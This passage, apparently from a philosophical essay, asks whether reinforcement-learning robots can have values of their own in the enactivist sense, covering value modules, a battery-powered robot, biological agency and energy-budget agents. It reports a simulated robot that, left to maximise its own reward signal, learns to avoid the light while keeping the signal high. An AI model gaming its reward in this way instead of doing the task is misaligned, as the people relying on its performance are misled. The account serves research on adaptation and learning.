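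Premise 5 is right that placing the reward module inside the machine's casing makes no difference, since the same rule produces the same signal wherever the hardware is. But a module can still be part of something with values of its own. On the enactive view, the test is whether the rest of the system needs its own activity to exist, so whether the argument applies to a particular machine depends on premise 3.

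### A value signal that lost its meaning

Di Paolo and colleagues also have an experimental argument against value modules. Rohde and Di Paolo simulated a two-wheeled robot with two on-off light sensors. They used artificial evolution to produce a small neural network that steered the robot towards lights and signalled how well the approach was going. The signal was surprisingly accurate.

The part of the network that produced the reward responded positively to the left sensor and negatively to the right one, which makes sense only given how the robot moved. The robot turned right until both sensors detected the light, then approached as the light moved in and out of the right sensor's range. Once it arrived, it circled the light with only the left sensor on, so this combination indicated success.

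The researchers then let the connections between the sensors and the motors change to maximize this signal. The robot quickly performed worse and ended up avoiding the light in a large circle, which kept the signal high. Di Paolo and colleagues call this *semantic drift*. The signal measured success well only while the robot behaved in its original way, and learning from the signal changed that behavior.

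The experiment shows that a component's recorded activity can look like that of a reward system even when the component is useless for learning. This is a warning for neuroscience, where researchers often identify reward signals by correlations in recorded activity. The experiment doesn't show that every value module drifts. A signal that measured the distance to the light directly would have kept its meaning. Di Paolo and colleagues accept that a value system can work when its wiring and context stay fixed, but they doubt that a living body, whose material is constantly changing, can keep them fixed.

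They describe an earlier robot by Di Paolo as an alternative that had no separate value module. Its artificial neurons adjusted their connections whenever their own activity left a target range. Artificial evolution selected networks that kept their activity in range and also approached lights. When Di Paolo swapped the left and right sensors, the robot at first moved away from the light but gradually learned to approach it again, although no robot had experienced such a swap during evolution.

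Swapping the sensors disturbed the neurons' activity, and the adjustments continued until the activity returned to range. The robot adapted without a reward signal, so the experiment is good evidence that this kind of recovery doesn't require a separate critic. It is weaker evidence that light had become valuable to the robot. Di Paolo chose the neurons' target range and the task of approaching lights, and the robot would have continued to exist even if it had failed at both.

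### A robot that lives on its battery

Suppose a robot's reward at each step is the change in its battery charge. Searching for a charger uses 2 units of charge per step, and reaching one adds 20. The robot learns where the chargers are and goes to one before it runs out of charge and stops.

The battery robot is a harder case for the enactivist than a robot that collects cans. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot imagined by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart that has to keep moving without falling off a table. They point out that one could add an arbitrary rule, such as staying on the left half of the table, and that breaking it would make no difference to the robot. Running out of charge does make a difference to the battery robot, because it can then do nothing.

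Froese and Ziemke answer that a robot that has run out of energy remains the same system, and will work again if someone recharges it a year later. A cell without energy falls apart, and supplying energy afterwards doesn't bring it back. On this view, the robot lacks the cell's need to keep acting in order to exist.

The ability to restart can't be the whole difference between the robot and a living thing, because some living things can also stop and restart. Tardigrades, which are tiny animals, can dry out until they have almost no detectable metabolism and revive in water years later. An enactivist could say that a dried tardigrade is only potentially alive, but then the stopped robot might be only potentially an agent.

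Suppose the manufacturer removes this ability by adding a fuse that destroys the robot's circuits when the charge reaches 0. The robot now ceases to exist if it fails. But this danger comes from one part, which the manufacturer could remove without making the robot work any worse. A cell can fall apart because it exists only as long as its membrane and metabolism keep renewing each other. The robot also still produces none of its own parts, so it satisfies premise 2 without being autopoietic. An enactivist who denies that this robot is autonomous therefore has to rely on self-production as well as the risk of destruction.

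If the sign of the reward were reversed, the robot would learn to drain its battery as fast as it could, so it would no longer seek what it needs to survive. If draining the battery is bad for the robot, then something is good for it regardless of its reward function, much as food is good for a rat whatever its critic rewards. If draining the battery isn't bad for the robot, then the original reward for charging wasn't tracking anything good for it either. Either way, the reward function doesn't determine what is good for the robot.

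Varela's broader definition of autonomy is kinder to the battery robot. Its movement depends on its charge, and its charge depends on its movement, so the two processes keep each other going. Some enactivists have developed definitions in this direction:

- *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* (2003) defines a kind of autonomy in which a system keeps certain essential variables within limits by adjusting how it behaves. These processes are partly independent of the metabolism that builds the body.
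- Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, discuss artificial agents whose values would rest on self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving. A human habit is a helpful comparison, since practicing it keeps it alive and neglect can make it disappear.
- Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, proposes "self-concern", a system's tendency to bring about states compatible with its own continuation.

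The battery robot seems to have some self-concern, and it comes close to the 2003 definition if charge counts as an essential variable. It has less of what Kiverstein and colleagues look for, because its program stays in memory whether or not the robot uses it. A robot that acted to preserve skills that would fade without practice would be a better candidate. The battery robot isn't alive and doesn't produce itself, but enactivists disagree about how much autonomy, in their sense, it could have.

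### Reward circuits in animals

Defenders of value modules can point out that animals have them too. In the dopamine and hunger experiments described earlier, the activity of specialized neurons depended on what the body needed, and natural selection presumably shaped these neurons. If a module's meaning must come from whatever designed it, a rat's hunger would have meaning only for evolution, which has no point of view.

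Enactivists can accept that these neurons exist. Di Paolo and colleagues grant that specific structures may play a fundamental part in how an animal evaluates things, but they object to treating the structure as the source of value, which they compare to saying that a car's speed is in the gas pedal. A hunger neuron contributes to an evaluation because it belongs to a body that will die without food.

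This answer is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a built-in critic is a sign of heteronomy. A rat also has a built-in critic, and on the enactive view its ends are still its own. The machine differs from the rat because it lacks the rest of the organism.

The answer also works better for hunger than for ends that have little to do with survival. Di Paolo and colleagues say that smoking isn't about survival in the way that breathing is, even if metabolism explains the addiction. They also discuss a person who takes an overdose of sleeping pills and whose body keeps working to stay alive. They conclude that an organism can have several conflicting sources of value, and that nobody yet knows how these combine into one self.

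In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama look for norms above the level of survival by locating error in a lack of coordination among an animal's goals and its patterns of sensing and acting. They give the example of a well-known mistake in which an infant who has repeatedly found a toy at place A watches someone hide it at place B but still reaches for A. This doesn't put the infant's life at risk, but it is a mistake because it conflicts with the infant's own goal of getting the toy. If this is right, a norm can belong to an agent without coming directly from self-production, and it is less clear why a machine couldn't have one.

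### Goals without self-production

Functional accounts of goals create a similar problem. On Butlin's account, the game-playing program DQN has goals because of how it learned, even though it doesn't maintain its own hardware. Bourgine and Stewart call a system cognitive if its sensations trigger actions that keep it within some limit, and they allow this definition to cover robots.

Froese and Ziemke object that someone outside the robot can choose the limit. They also think that Bourgine and Stewart's definition of action is too broad, because every interaction changes a system's relation to its surroundings. If the wind blows a robot across the table, we can't tell from the definition whether the robot or the wind is acting. They think we can say which changes are a system's own doing only if the system maintains its own identity.

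That works against Bourgine and Stewart's definition, but Butlin's can handle it. Learning changed DQN's outputs because of their effects on later feedback, whereas wind doesn't learn. We can therefore identify DQN's actions without knowing whether it would survive a power cut.

The enactivist's remaining reply is that DQN has a goal but nothing at stake, because a lost game lowers its score but does it no other harm. This seems to be a real difference between DQN and a rat, but it doesn't show that DQN has no goals. It is better to separate having a goal from having something at stake. A learning process can give a machine a goal, and self-production, if enactivists are right, can make that goal matter to it.

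### Doubts about biological agency

A more basic objection is that organisms may not have the special kind of agency that robots supposedly lack. DiFrisco and Gawne (2024), in *Biological agency*, examine the claim that all organisms, with or without a nervous system, are capable of goal-directed and self-determining activity. Some supporters add that neither physiological and developmental mechanisms nor natural selection can explain this capacity. DiFrisco and Gawne find this theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. They think that complex feedback mechanisms at several scales, produced by natural selection, explain the same phenomena better. They also see no empirical evidence that the agency perspective could advance experimental research.

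If they are right, a rat differs from the battery robot in having far more feedback mechanisms, shaped by a long history of selection. An engineer could narrow the gap by adding more feedback, and no threshold would separate machines from living things.

An enactivist can answer that self-production is compatible with mechanistic explanation. Di Paolo and colleagues reject any "mysterious vitalism", and the processes that make up a living cell are ordinary chemistry. Froese and Ziemke quote Thompson's point that natural selection presupposes individuals that are already organized and can reproduce, so it can't be the original source of that organization. Enactivists can also cite the experiments on robots with drifting value signals and swapped sensors.

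These replies only partly answer the objection. The first is fair, because enactivists who accept mechanistic explanations aren't making the strong claim that DiFrisco and Gawne reject. The point about natural selection is a good one about the origin of life, but it doesn't show that feedback and selection leave anything unexplained in a bacterium today. The robot experiments are useful research on adaptation, but feedback can explain each of them without any mention of value or concern. Enactivists may have a good account of what it means for something to be good for an organism, but no one has shown that it predicts behavior the feedback account can't.

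### An agent that has to pay for itself

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, combine an evolutionary view of learning with an idea close to enactivism. They take up Abel and colleagues' complaint that reinforcement learning has no standard model of an agent. Evolution might seem to provide one, because it explains where an organism's reward function came from. They also suggest that a similar process could produce reward functions within a lifetime. Patterns of neural activity would copy themselves with variations and compete, and some could serve as reward functions. They acknowledge that such mechanisms in the brain are hypothetical.

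But Hamidi and Deacon argue that an agent can't be defined in terms of evolution, because evolution requires systems that already maintain and copy themselves, and the theory doesn't explain how such systems work. They turn instead to thermodynamics. A body left alone drifts towards equilibrium with its surroundings, which for an organism means death. Metabolism prevents this by constantly using energy and materials. Hamidi and Deacon think any formal definition of an agent must start from a system that keeps itself out of equilibrium in this way. They consider this necessary but not sufficient for explaining agency in animals with nervous systems.

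For reinforcement learning, the most immediate change would be in how models treat limited resources. Current models usually limit the complexity of the policy, which one can write as

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\, I(S;A)$$

- $\mathbb{E}[G]$ is the expected return.
- $I(S;A)$ is the information that the agent's actions carry about the states it is in. It is 0 bits if the agent always does the same thing, and 2 bits if it has a different action for each of four equally likely states.
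- $\lambda$ is the price the designer puts on each bit.

Hamidi and Deacon object that information is only a stand-in for the real cost of running a brain. They would prefer a model that includes the resources themselves. A simple version might keep track of the agent's energy, $E$:

$$E_{t+1} = E_t + \text{food}_t - \text{cost of acting}_t - \text{cost of computing}_t$$

The agent's life ends when $E$ reaches 0. Suppose a simple policy uses 0 bits, finds 2 units of food per step and burns 1. A complex one uses 2 bits, finds 3.5 units and burns 3. If return is the food found per step, the complex policy scores higher under the first formula whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.75, so the result depends on the $\lambda$ the designer chooses. In the energy model, both agents survive, because the simple one gains 1 unit per step and the complex one gains 0.5. If each then finds 1 unit less per step,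 the simple agent's energy stays constant, while a complex agent with 10 units stored dies after 20 steps.

In this model, a policy only has to keep the agent alive long enough, not be the best possible one. Hamidi and Deacon see this as closer to how evolution works. In a simulation, however, the designer still chooses how much energy each activity uses, whereas in a physical robot the hardware and the laws of physics would determine it.

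An agent with an energy budget is still much like the battery robot. To be an agent in Hamidi and Deacon's sense, it would also have to use its energy to maintain and rebuild the parts that sense, learn and act. Defining agency this way would also change the agent's boundary. Sutton and Barto place a robot's battery and arm outside the agent because the learner can't change them at will. If an agent is whatever maintains itself, the battery and arm are part of it, along with the critic.

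### Has anyone built one?

Hamidi and Deacon don't build a reinforcement learning system of this kind. They cite Thermina, a minimal model of an autonomous agent that Miguel Aguilera and Xabier Barandiaran published in 2024, among the theories of agency that start from metabolism. They also cite work by Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley, who added limited resources to an evolutionary algorithm in 2020 and got better solutions. That work supports using scarcity in place of a detailed objective, but it doesn't involve a learner that maintains its own body.

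Belikov proposes, as future work, a related experiment for agents with intrinsic rewards. Such agents can settle into a behavior that keeps their reward high without accomplishing anything useful. The experiment would limit the resources in the environment, making some of these behaviors impossible to sustain, and test whether this pushes agents towards more useful ones.

The Ents in Bailey's simulation come closer in some ways, since they eat, starve, reproduce and pass on changing reward weights. But the simulation supplies their bodies and the neural network that controls them, and the Ents don't have to maintain either. No one appears to have built a reinforcement learning agent that produces its own parts.

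Froese and Ziemke call this "the hard problem of enactive AI". An engineer can't design the agent directly, because its identity would then come from the engineer. Artificial evolution doesn't solve the problem either, because someone has to specify the individuals it selects. The engineer would have to create conditions in which an agent forms by itself and only then begins to behave in the desired way. Froese and Ziemke expect such a machine to be unusually robust, because it would maintain its whole organization, including the mechanisms that maintain it.

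Enactivists also disagree on whether a computer simulation could qualify as autonomous. A simulated cell might rebuild its simulated membrane at every step, but the computer running it would stay intact if the cell died. Froese and Ziemke leave the question open and treat simulations as tools for working out what a theory implies. Chemists who try to make artificial cells avoid this difficulty because a real membrane that fails to renew itself falls apart.
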